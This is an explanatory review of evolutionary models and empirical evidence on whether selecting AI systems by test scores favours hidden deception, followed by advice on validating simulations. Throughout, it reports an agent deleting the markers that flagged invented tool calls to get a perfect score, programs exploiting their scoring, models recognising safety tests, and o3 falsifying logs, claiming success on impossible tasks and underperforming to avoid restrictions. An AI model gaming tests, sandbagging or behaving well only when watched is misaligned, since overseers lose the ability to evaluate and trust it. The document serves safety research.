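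Suppose capability can contribute at most 1.5 to fitness and deception at most 0.5. Because they vary independently, programs can get close to both limits at once, and the highest reachable fitness is 2. With η-locking, average fitness approaches 2, so the average contributions of both must approach their limits. If deception contributed only 0.3 on average, for example, average fitness could be at most 1.8.

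The amount that deception adds to fitness affects how quickly this process runs but not its outcome. If deception added only 0.01 to a fitness of 1.5, a deceptive variant would need about 690 generations to grow from 1% to half the population.

Whether the contributions are added matters less than whether they are independent, since multiplying them would lead to the same result. Suppose each unit of fitness gained through deception reduced the fitness from capability by two units, perhaps because both used the same limited resources. The fittest programs would then be completely honest. If the reduction were half a unit, they would be as deceptive as possible. Harris doesn't estimate the size of any such reduction, and more capable systems may well be better at deceiving people, in which case selection for either trait would also promote the other.

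### Survival of the flattest

The lineage exponent depends on how good a program's descendants are as well as on the program itself. For the same reason, a less fit but more robust type can win under random mutation, an effect called survival of the flattest. In an appendix, Harris calculates this effect for a bell-shaped fitness peak, where fitness is highest for one combination of traits and falls as the traits move away from it.

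The result depends on the height of the peak, f₀, and on the mutation ratio ν, which is the variance of mutation divided by the squared width of the peak. With two traits, the population around the peak grows in the long run by a factor of

λ = f₀ ÷ (1 + (ν + √(ν² + 4ν)) ÷ 2)

per generation. For a peak of height 1 with ν = 1, the fraction in the denominator is (1 + √5) ÷ 2, or 1.618, so λ is 1 ÷ 2.618 = 0.38. For a peak of height 0.5 with ν = 0.01, it is 0.105, so λ is 0.5 ÷ 1.105 = 0.45. The lower peak wins because it is ten times as wide and mutation pushes fewer offspring off it. (Both populations shrink at these values, but only the ratio between them affects their shares.)

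The next table compares the same two peaks at other rates of mutation.

| ν for the high, narrow peak | ν for the low, wide peak | Growth on the narrow peak | Growth on the wide peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

*Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding* reports the same pattern for simulated RNA molecules. The mutation rate determined whether the faster-replicating population or the more robust one survived, and the more robust one died out when mutation was rare. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) shows in a related model that a population can go extinct even on a very high fitness peak if the peak is steep and mutation is strong enough.

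The number of traits also matters, because mutation can damage each of them. With 20 traits instead of two, the wide peak wins even in the top row of the table, by 0.45 to 0.37.

Harris does not draw this inference, but the same reasoning can be applied to hidden misalignment. A hidden harmful trait sits on a narrow peak if it depends on a precise arrangement of a model's weights that retraining easily destroys. Heavy retraining between generations could then eliminate the trait even if having it raised the test score, while light retraining would let it spread. But if alignment is more fragile than the hidden trait, heavy retraining would favour the trait.

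The available evidence gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which hidden "backdoor" behaviours survived safety training, and studies of how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, such as its refusal of harmful requests. However, researchers planted those backdoors deliberately, and a habit of refusing may be more fragile than the values behind it. The inference also applies only to random changes, and a system that designed its own successor could take care to preserve a trait that random retraining would destroy.

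### Replacing human judgment with objective criteria

Harris suggests that purely automated assessment, such as scores on task benchmarks, might reduce selection for deceiving people. If human opinion does not affect how much computing power a program receives, it gains no extra offspring by misleading people, and f_D disappears from the formula. Programs that deceive people could still exist, however.

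Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the automated criteria. The deception theorem also applies to this case. If f_D is any score that a program gains by gaming the benchmark, and gaming and capability are again assumed to evolve independently, then gaming approaches its maximum by the same proof.

Lo and Zhao cite an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers the check relied on. No human judge was involved, but the agent had still disabled a check on false statements. Volkswagen's emissions software similarly exploited an automatic test. Gong and colleagues cite evidence from some training experiments that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) can generalise to broader misbehaviour. If the same happens over generations, selection for gaming could make deception of people more common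 even though nothing rewards it directly.

The proposal works best where the criterion is the goal itself, as with a sorted list or a computer-checked proof. Automatic tests for honesty or for harm after release are much harder to write, and removing people from the assessment may remove the only evaluators who would notice that a benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful. Lo and Zhao want people to keep the power to reject unsafe modifications. However, a human veto also affects which programs leave offspring, so a program that can hide a fault from the reviewer regains an advantage.

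### When rare programs cause catastrophes

Harris also asks whether rising fitness leads to good outcomes. Let μ(f) be the average true value of programs with fitness f. With η-locking and a finite f\*, the population's expected true value approaches μ(f\*), provided that μ is bounded and has no sudden jumps. But μ(f\*) might be low if the fittest programs are also the most deceptive.

The result can fail if rare programs do unlimited harm. In Harris's example, true value is the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity for a program with a fitness of zero, so a single such program outweighs all the good ones. If harm is very large but limited, the theorem holds, though average true value may stay negative for a long time. For example, if ordinary programs have a true value of 1 and catastrophic ones −1,000,000, the average is positive only once fewer than about one program in a million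 is catastrophic.

The theorem also concerns an average over the programs running at a given time, but a catastrophe may be irreversible, in which case the risks in successive generations accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% in the first generation and halves in each generation after that, the total risk levels off at about 19%. If the chance falls more slowly, to 10% ÷ t in generation t, the total risk reaches 41% after 100 generations and approaches 100% over time, even though the risk in each generation approaches zero.

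If fitness has no upper limit, it may not even converge. Harris describes a line of programs in which each is so much fitter than the last that its offspring outnumber everything older. Suppose 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 1% are the next program in the line and 89% have a fitness of zero. Average fitness then grows without limit while almost 89% of the population remains at zero. If zero-fitness programs are dangerous, most of the population is dangerous despite the rising average.

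### Harris's omissions

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. It leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic interaction between lineages, and coalitions. AI systems and humans don't respond to each other. Programs can't change how they design successors in response to the current population. The tree rules out recombination, merged codebases, and partial reuse of earlier systems.

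Some of these omissions could change the results in either direction. If lineages could share code, a useful improvement would spread without its inventor's lineage taking over, but so would a method of deceiving evaluators. Evaluators who discovered the deception could stop rewarding it, which would reduce the fitness of every program that relied on it. Programs that could predict this response might deceive only when they were unlikely to be caught.

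In the model, a program's fitness also never changes, so a locked copy of a good program stays good forever. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers an environment that rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. If every copy in a lineage always completes the task, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, so it has an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. A lineage in which some copies follow the rule would survive, but a program that always completes the task could never produce such a lineage by copying itself exactly.

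## Comparing the simulations with evolved programs and trained models

Eicher placed deceptive beliefs in the starting population, and Harris assumed that programs could gain fitness by deceiving evaluators. Only working systems can show whether selection produces such traits without anyone building them in. The clearest case of this is about 25 years old and involves no AI model. Agents and programs built with language models now often exploit their tests, but usually because a capable model found the exploit in one step or because training rewarded it. Little evidence suggests that these exploits needed many generations of selection.

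A case supports the simulations only if later systems inherit the trait from earlier ones and the trait spreads because it helps them pass tests. The main rival explanation is that the systems became more capable, since a system that is better at its work may also be better at spotting a test or a flaw in the scoring.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One came from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms evolve when mutation is frequent. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. To study resistance to harmful mutations in isolation, Ofria tried to stop replication rates from rising.

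After every mutation, his system paused and ran the new organism alone in a test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the others in the population.

Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. In the simulations, they would count as hidden misaligned variants, because they had a perfect test score and still had the trait the test was meant to remove.

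Ofria then made the test harder to recognise by drawing its inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met in normal life. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now skipped, some of the time, the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed went on to replicate faster.

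Repeating the test might not have solved the problem either. An organism that performs the tasks half the time would pass ten independent tests in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that performs them 95% of the time would pass all ten about 60% of the time. It would gain less speed from skipping tasks, but even a small gain can spread over enough generations.

The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and delete any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Ofria did not need a separate test because he could easily measure what he cared about in the main population, which evaluators of AI systems can rarely do.

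This case meets both conditions, because the organisms inherited their code and the deletion rule removed fast replicators that behaved the same in the test as outside it. Greater capability is a poor explanation, because stopping replication in response to particular inputs was useful only for passing the test.

Ofria's result is also stronger evidence than a simulation that starts with deceptive traits in the population. In Eicher's program, selection can only make existing deceptive beliefs more or less common. Ofria wrote no organism that recognised the test, so mutation had to build one from ordinary instructions. This shows that ordinary variation can produce such a trait. When Ofria changed the test, a different strategy evolved.

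Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, counts the case as a real example of a "treacherous turn". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term for an AI that behaves well under observation until good behaviour no longer serves its goals. The organisms' outward behaviour matches this description, but Bostrom had in mind a system that plans, and these organisms did not plan.

Ofria's test also differs from AI testing in that it penalized exactly the trait that was rewarded in the main population, so any organism that passed the test and kept the trait had an immediate advantage. Harmful values do not necessarily give an AI model such an advantage. They would spread only if they were correlated with something that developers or users select for.

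The anecdote also can't show how often tests fail in this way. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, so there was no reason to include experiments in which the test worked.

### Programs that exploited their scoring

Several other stories in the collection involve GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. A program's fitness is the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted.

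In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the file. Because of how the researchers had written the test, that program and all its competitors then received perfect scores. This cannot happen in the simulations, where a system's score depends only on its own traits.

These experiments had both inheritance and selection, and the programs had no general ability that could explain the result. But the researchers noticed each exploit, and GenProg produced working repairs after they changed the scoring or banned certain behaviour. Broken output is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, whereas the simulations are about harm that stays hidden.

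### A coding agent that removed the markers

In evolutionary search over AI agents, a language model writes the mutations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent and generated 80 modified agents from it and its descendants. The starting agent scored 20% on a set of software repair tasks, and the best agent scored 50%. Most of the gain seems to have been real, because on a different benchmark that played no part in selection, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the same best agent scored 28.9%.

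The known case of gaming comes from a separate run with a different goal. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes invented a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues wanted to see whether the search could fix this. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn two points on each, one for a log with no invented tool use and one for using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented calls, the scoring relied on markers that the agent's code added to its log when it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had invented the call.

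Over 150 iterations, the best honest agent reached an average of 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and had not fixed the underlying problem.

Descendants would inherit this change because it was part of the agent's code. Selection would also favour it, because the search chose parents roughly in proportion to their scores. If both agents had the same number of existing offspring, the cheating agent would become a parent about 20% more often than the honest one. However, the trait originated in a single rewrite by a language model, not through selection, and Zhang and colleagues describe how it arose but not whether it spread.

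The agents could not see the code that checked for invented tool use. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it, but give no rates. This suggests that how often exploits arise depends on what the model writing the mutations knows about the test. Mutations in Eicher's simulation are random, so they do not depend on knowledge of the test.

### Does a stronger model produce more exploits?

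*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compared two language models in the same evolutionary search. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. In some runs, a separate AI agent inspected each new program and barred it from becoming a parent if it exploited the scoring. The table shows averages or best results from two runs per setting.

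| Model that writes the programs | Detector | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Highest score of any kind | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | Off | 452 | Not checked | Over 10 billion | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | On | 101 | 0% | 2.627 | 2.627 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | Off | 110 | Not checked | 2.636 | 2.636 |

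The difference between the models is too large to be due to chance. If the weaker model had produced exploits at the stronger model's rate, about 16 of its roughly 200 programs would have been exploits, but the detector flagged none. Missed exploits probably don't explain this, because no impossible scores appeared with the detector off either.

Here, model capability explains the exploits better than selection does. The detector removed flagged programs from the pool of parents, so most exploits must have been newly invented rather than inherited. However, the comparison covers only two models and one task, and the models may differ in more than capability.

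The runs without the detector are a better test of how selection acts on an exploit. Each of the five groups in the search held at most five programs, and 70% of parents came from the top fifth by score. A program with an impossible score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of new programs in its group. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one such program could make further search meaningless.

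Their results don't support this. They report that the detector helped the stronger model, but the highest valid score was the same without it. When the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the score was slightly higher without the detector. The search may have found its best valid solution before an exploit took over, or the language model may have written valid programs even when it started from an invalid one, which random mutation would rarely do.

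*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, suggests that exploits also occur in other tasks. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. Exploits were still common after an AI critic had checked the scoring for known weaknesses. One user described a program that had redefined what the length of a list meant. The study gives some idea of how varied exploits are, but it doesn't report rates for comparing models or generations.

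### A search in which gaming became rarer

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found the opposite trend. Their system, AIDE², rewrote the code of an AI research agent 99 times over eight days and kept seven rewrites. An agent had access to one score while working on a task, but the system selected agents by their results on hidden data. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

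The researchers then measured gaming on writing faster code for graphics processors, a type of task that was not used in selection. Each agent could see how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers checked how much of the speedup remained when the code ran inside programs that train neural networks. By this measure, the starting agent gamed the visible score in 55% of 38 cases, the agent from step 47 in 39%, and the final agent in 32%.

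These percentages are 21, 15 and 12 cases. If the cases were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about twice its typical error, so the fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The engineers' agent gamed the score in 15 cases, which is too close to 12 to show a difference. All the measurements come from one lineage, although Srikanth and colleagues ran the whole search three times.

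The result fits the Price equation, though it contradicts the simple prediction that selection on scores increases gaming. A habit of raising the visible score at the expense of performance on unseen data would lower the hidden score, so selection should work against it. Every agent used the same language model during selection, so a stronger model can't explain the fall in gaming. The agents also became better at research, which shows that greater skill doesn't necessarily bring more gaming.

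Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is a reminder that hidden data will decide the score, which the final agent adds to every request for code it sends to the language model. The agent also has a rule that penalises suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed past runs, the rule never changed a choice. It seems to have persisted without any benefit, as a neutral gene can when it is inherited alongside useful ones.

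The final agent also patched a scoring script that had crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the patch could also raise the agent's own score, and selection on that score would be just as likely to keep an exploit that raised it by the same amount.

*Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, also reports gains that carried over to new tasks. Its agents can rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites. In one domain, agents wrote scoring rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search selected agents for how well their rules trained the robot to walk forward, and they were then tested on writing rules for raising its body as high as possible. The median score on the new task rose from 0.060 to 0.372 over five runs. A rule that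 simply rewarded height scored 0.348. An agent that had only exploited the walking test would probably have done badly on the new task. The tests measured skill but not honesty or safety.

The way researchers separate selection from final testing affects how much such results prove. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that improve agents, starts its final test only after freezing the selected agent, and doesn't return the results to the model that changed the agent. It also scans web results for leaked answers, because a model with internet access could look them up instead of improving the agent.

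### Measured decline and conjectured deception

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* predicts a widening gap between agents' behaviour under evaluation and their behaviour in use, but does not measure it. It calls this "deceptive evolution" and lists it among seven effects predicted to reinforce one another. The survey also divides the ways of attacking such agents into 25 categories and rates 17 as critical, but these ratings are the researchers' judgements.

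Its own experiments address a narrower question. The researchers tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework for self-modifying agents, and the harmful content persisted through the agent's updates in all 40. This is good evidence of inheritance, but the researchers supplied the harmful content, so its persistence doesn't show that selection would favour it over harmless content.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that all the models it tested became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves. For example, some refused fewer harmful requests. There was no population of competing versions, so the change resembles mutation in a harmful direction more than selection, and it would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Ordinary safety tests detected the decline, so an evaluator could have rejected the affected models.

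Selection over generations may not be the most effective way to find loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared several ways of using language models to search for loopholes in written regulations. The figures are the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of many separate attempts | 54% | 44% | 61% |
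| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Separate attempts, which inherit nothing from one another, did as well as evolutionary search on two of the three sets. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts one model's weights to raise its score, did best on the historical rules. The study suggests that reinforcement learning adapts better after someone closes the first loopholes. Finding that AI systems exploit a test therefore gives little evidence about whether an evolutionary process produced the behaviour.

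### Test awareness in successive language models

Evaluation awareness is the closest counterpart in language models to what Ofria's organisms evolved. Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 by asking models whether conversations came from tests or real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that all the models classified conversations as tests more often than the data justified, and that newer generations showed the same bias.

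This bias matters when interpreting later trends. A model that labels 80% of tests and 75% of real conversations as tests can barely tell the two apart. A rise in the first figure shows growing awareness only if the second doesn't rise with it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore uses 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. It also collects new test records from each model, so that they reflect the model's own behaviour, whereas the earlier study used fixed transcripts.

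In 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from near zero to almost the level of US models within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). The laboratory used a test developed by Anthropic, placing the models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores of 60% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

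New releases inherit data, methods and sometimes weights from earlier ones. But a few months allow only one or two releases, which gives selection very little time to spread a rare trait. Neo Research attributes the rise to a broader gain in capability. Familiarity with the test could also contribute, because the test is popular and newer models may have been trained on text about it. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

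*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) follows a single model through training, which makes the cause easier to trace. It examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training itself included no alignment tests during this period, so pressure to pass them can't have caused the rise.

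The researchers think that reasoning about how a task is scored helps a model earn reward in general, and that the habit carries over to alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain why the habit grew, because it also grew in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The share of misaligned actions showed no clear overall change on the test where the researchers tracked it most closely, so reasoning more about scoring didn't simply make the model look better.

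Selection could still act between releases. If a company turns each kind of misbehaviour it catches into a new test and then improves its models' scores on that test, it may keep favouring models that behave well only when they expect someone to check. This is close to what the simulations predict. OpenAI has raised the possibility but has not measured it.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

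A test can select for awareness of being tested only if aware models answer differently from unaware ones. The evidence on whether they do conflicts. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In that case, awareness would raise the test score, and selection could favour it.

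*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* found much smaller effects. The researchers inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of eight open-weight models and compared the models' answers on four benchmarks. They also compared reasoning that spontaneously mentioned a test with reasoning that didn't. Some models' answers changed moderately on particular benchmarks, but most effects were small. The models may have settled on an answer before mentioning the test, or may have been aware of it without saying so.

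By contrast, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models mentioned tests more often, and this raised their measured safety. Differences in models and benchmarks could explain the disagreement. Until researchers know when awareness affects answers, a modeller should try a range of values for its effect on the test score, including zero.

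### Honesty or silence after alignment training

OpenAI also compared a version of o3 from late in its capability training with the released model, which had since undergone alignment training. The table shows how often each version reasoned about scoring or oversight and how often it took a misaligned action.

| Test | Reasoning about oversight, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
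|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Reporting success on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success on the log test came from the model becoming honest or merely no longer writing down its reasoning about oversight, because both would produce the same figures. On the third test, misaligned actions and reasoning about oversight both increased. Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research works with OpenAI on these tests, reports that some of the alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness.

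These measurements compare one model before and after later training. They don't come from a controlled experiment on training against a detector, so they don't establish which part of the later training caused each change. OpenAI warns that training directly against signs of such reasoning may make a model better at avoiding detection instead of removing the problem.

Training for an audience's approval carries a similar risk. In the bidding experiment from the first section, language models optimised only for winning became highly deceptive. Deception was the easier way to win there, but a setting where the audience can check each claim might reward honesty.

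### Making the test look like real use

Ofria's second test drew its inputs from normal life, and OpenAI researchers have tried something similar. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rate after release. Models showed about as much evaluation awareness in these simulated conversations as in real use, and far more in traditional tests.

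The study also measured whether test results track real changes between releases. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, a traditional test built from difficult prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, hardly better than chance. The simulated conversations predicted it in 12 of 13. The exact rates are uncertain with so few cases, but a traditional test this weak would provide little information for selecting the release that behaves better in use.

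The newer method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many of them hardly changed. Its largest error was for a form of reward hacking that was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

A realistic test can also miss rare behaviour. The study set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000, so a model that misbehaved less often could pass. Organisms passed Ofria's randomised test in a similar way, by performing the forbidden tasks only some of the time.

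## Judging and reporting a simulation

Evidence from working systems can show whether something like a simulated process happens in practice, but a modeller also needs to know whether the simulation itself is sound. Its results may come from a programming mistake, an unusual setting or a run that stopped too early. Five checks catch most of these problems. A simulation that passes them can still support only some kinds of claim, however small its p-values are.

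*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes errors from artefacts. An error is a mismatch between what a program does and what its developer thinks it does. An artefact is a result that comes from an assumption the developer considered unimportant. For example, a modeller might put agents on a square grid for convenience and not realise that the main result would disappear on a hexagonal one. It makes sense to look for errors first, because there is little point in studying assumptions that the program doesn't implement.

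### Cases with known answers

The first check is to run the program on a case that the modeller can solve another way. In the five-system example, B must reach fixation in generation 3. When chance plays a part, Kimura's formula predicts that a single hidden variant with a 4.2% advantage takes over a population of 300 in about 8% of runs, so between about 740 and 860 of 10,000 runs should end in a takeover. A program that mistakenly replaced one system at a time, instead of a whole generation, would produce only about 400 takeovers, so this check would reveal the error.

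Some errors come from the way computers store numbers. Galán and colleagues point out that standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as slightly less than zero. If a simulated test passed any system with a total score of zero or more, the program would wrongly fail a system with belief scores of 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2.

### Runs without selection or mutation

Next, the modeller switches off mutation and selection, the latter by setting β to zero. Every system then has the same chance of being a parent. Single runs will drift, but the average score and true value over many runs should stay where they started. If they don't, the program contains an error. These runs also provide a baseline for how fast a population becomes uniform by chance. With 300 systems, it takes about 600 generations on average for all of them to descend from the same starting system.

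With selection on and mutation off, the highest score on a fixed test should never rise. With mutation on and selection off, any trend in true value must come from mutation. If true value falls as fast without selection as it does in the full simulation, the test isn't causing the fall, though a reader who saw only the full simulation might think it was.

### Varying every input

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, show how much a simulation's results can depend on its settings. They rebuilt a simulation of norms of cooperation that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1986. Each of 20 agents had a level of boldness, which determined how readily it cheated, and a level of vengefulness, which determined how readily it punished cheats even though doing so lowered its own score. More successful agents left more copies of themselves. In one version, agents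 also punished those who saw cheating and did nothing. The norm against cheating became established in all five of Axelrod's runs of this version, each lasting 100 generations. Axelrod concluded that this second kind of punishment could prevent cheating if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always established, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Other settings mattered too:

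| Change to Axelrod's settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | The norm collapses sooner and recovers less often |
| Cost and penalty of punishing non-punishers divided by 10 | The norm collapses quickly |
| Reward for cheating raised from 3 to 10 | The norm lasts in almost all runs |

Surprisingly, vengefulness declines when cheating pays little. Agents then cheat only when nobody is likely to see them, so agents that fail to punish are rarely caught. Vengefulness keeps falling until cheating becomes safe. A larger reward keeps some cheating visible, so punishment remains worthwhile.

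The inputs to vary in a simulation of AI testing include ρ, β, the population size, the number of generations, the starting share of hidden variants, and the rate and direction of mutation. Where nobody has measured an input, the range should be wide enough to include, for example, cases where hidden variants score worse than aligned systems. Trying five values for each of six inputs gives 15,625 combinations, and running each combination 50 times takes more than 780,000 runs. If that is too many, the modeller can draw combinations at random and report how often the conclusion holds.

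Reporting where the conclusion reverses is even more useful. In Eicher's three-cluster model, for example, removing neutral beliefs raises the average true value if the benign cluster has more than four beliefs for every three in the deceptive cluster, and lowers it if the ratio is smaller. Readers who disagree about that ratio can then see which result their own estimate implies.

### Changing one structural assumption at a time

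Some assumptions are rules rather than numbers, such as how a simulation selects which agents to copy. Many selection rules fit Axelrod's idea that successful agents leave more copies, and Galan and Izquierdo tried three besides his own. One repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the one with the higher payoff. Under that rule, the norm almost always collapsed, and it did so quickly. When nobody cheats, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs, so it changes only through mutation and drift. The alternative rules involved more chance, so vengefulness could drift further before the next act of cheating.

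A modeller could replace graded selection with a pass mark. In the five-system example, this change alone can determine whether the average true value rises or falls after one generation. The modeller could also give each system two parents, replace normal test error with rare large errors, or let systems recognise the test. By changing one rule at a time, the modeller can see which change caused a different result.

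Real data can also rule out some simulation structures. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, recommend pattern-oriented modelling, in which the modeller lists patterns seen in the real system and designs the simulation so that it could reproduce them. For example, the close resemblance between sibling models on Hugging Face rules out a simulation in which traits mutate only independently and at random. Many simulations can match a single pattern, so it is better to require a match to several patterns.

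Agreement between variants of a model is weak evidence for a result if the variants share a doubtful assumption. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2020), in *The Computational Philosophy*, warn against basing confidence on models with similar implausible assumptions. Every variant suggested here assumes that new systems inherit hidden traits from systems that passed, so their agreement could not show that real AI systems do.

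### Publishing the code and settings

According to Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, nobody except the original developer has ever replicated most agent-based models, apart from a few classics. Incomplete descriptions are one obstacle. Grimm and colleagues maintain a standard format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which has seven elements. A description of an AI testing simulation could use them like this:

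| Element | What to describe |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question, and the real patterns for judging the model |
| Entities, state variables and scales | What a system consists of, how many there are, and what a generation stands for |
| Process overview and scheduling | The order of testing, selection, copying and mutation |
| Design concepts | Where chance enters, and which results the rules impose directly |
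| Initialization | How the program draws the starting scores and true values |
| Input data | Any outside data that drive the simulation, such as a record of changes to a real test |
| Submodels | The exact formulas for scoring, selection and mutation |

Grimm and colleagues consider "to explore" too vague as a purpose, because nobody can judge whether the model has achieved it. They also find that modellers often describe the model they have in mind instead of the one they programmed. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". A full description usually takes five to ten pages, so it often appears in a supplement, with a summary in the paper.

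The code should also be public, with the settings and random seeds for each result. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that sharing code makes errors easier to find and fix, and they note that replication attempts have sometimes exposed critical errors. Rerunning the original code shows only that it gives the same output. To check whether the written description matches the code, someone has to write a new program from the description and compare the results. Eicher has published the code and a table of settings, so other researchers could run both checks.

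### What a p-value from simulated runs means

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. In a simulation, researchers can make almost any p-value small by adding runs. Suppose two settings differ by 0.01 in average final true value, and single runs at each setting have a standard deviation of 0.125, as in Eicher's three-cluster model when the clusters are equally large. Both cases in the table use an observed difference of exactly 0.01.

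| Runs per setting | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | −0.039 to 0.059 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.00006 |

With 50,000 runs per setting, the p-value would be about 10⁻³⁶, but the effect would be just as small as with fewer runs. A random run at the better setting would beat a random run at the worse one only 52% of the time. In Eicher's simplest model, raising ρ from 0.50 to about 0.53 would increase true value by the same amount.

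In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues cite a study that simulated lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed on rocky reefs under three assumptions about how lobsters feed. With about 24,000 runs, the p-value for a difference between the assumptions was below 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers nevertheless compared the results by eye and concluded that the assumption made little difference. The published numbers suggest they were right, because in an ordinary analysis of variance those numbers would mean that the feeding assumption explained about 0.6% of the variation between runs.

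White and colleagues also object that the modeller already knows the answer to the question being tested, because a program with two different settings will nearly always produce at least slightly different results. They recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and then reporting the size of the effect. Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, likewise argues that the size of an effect matters much more than its existence.

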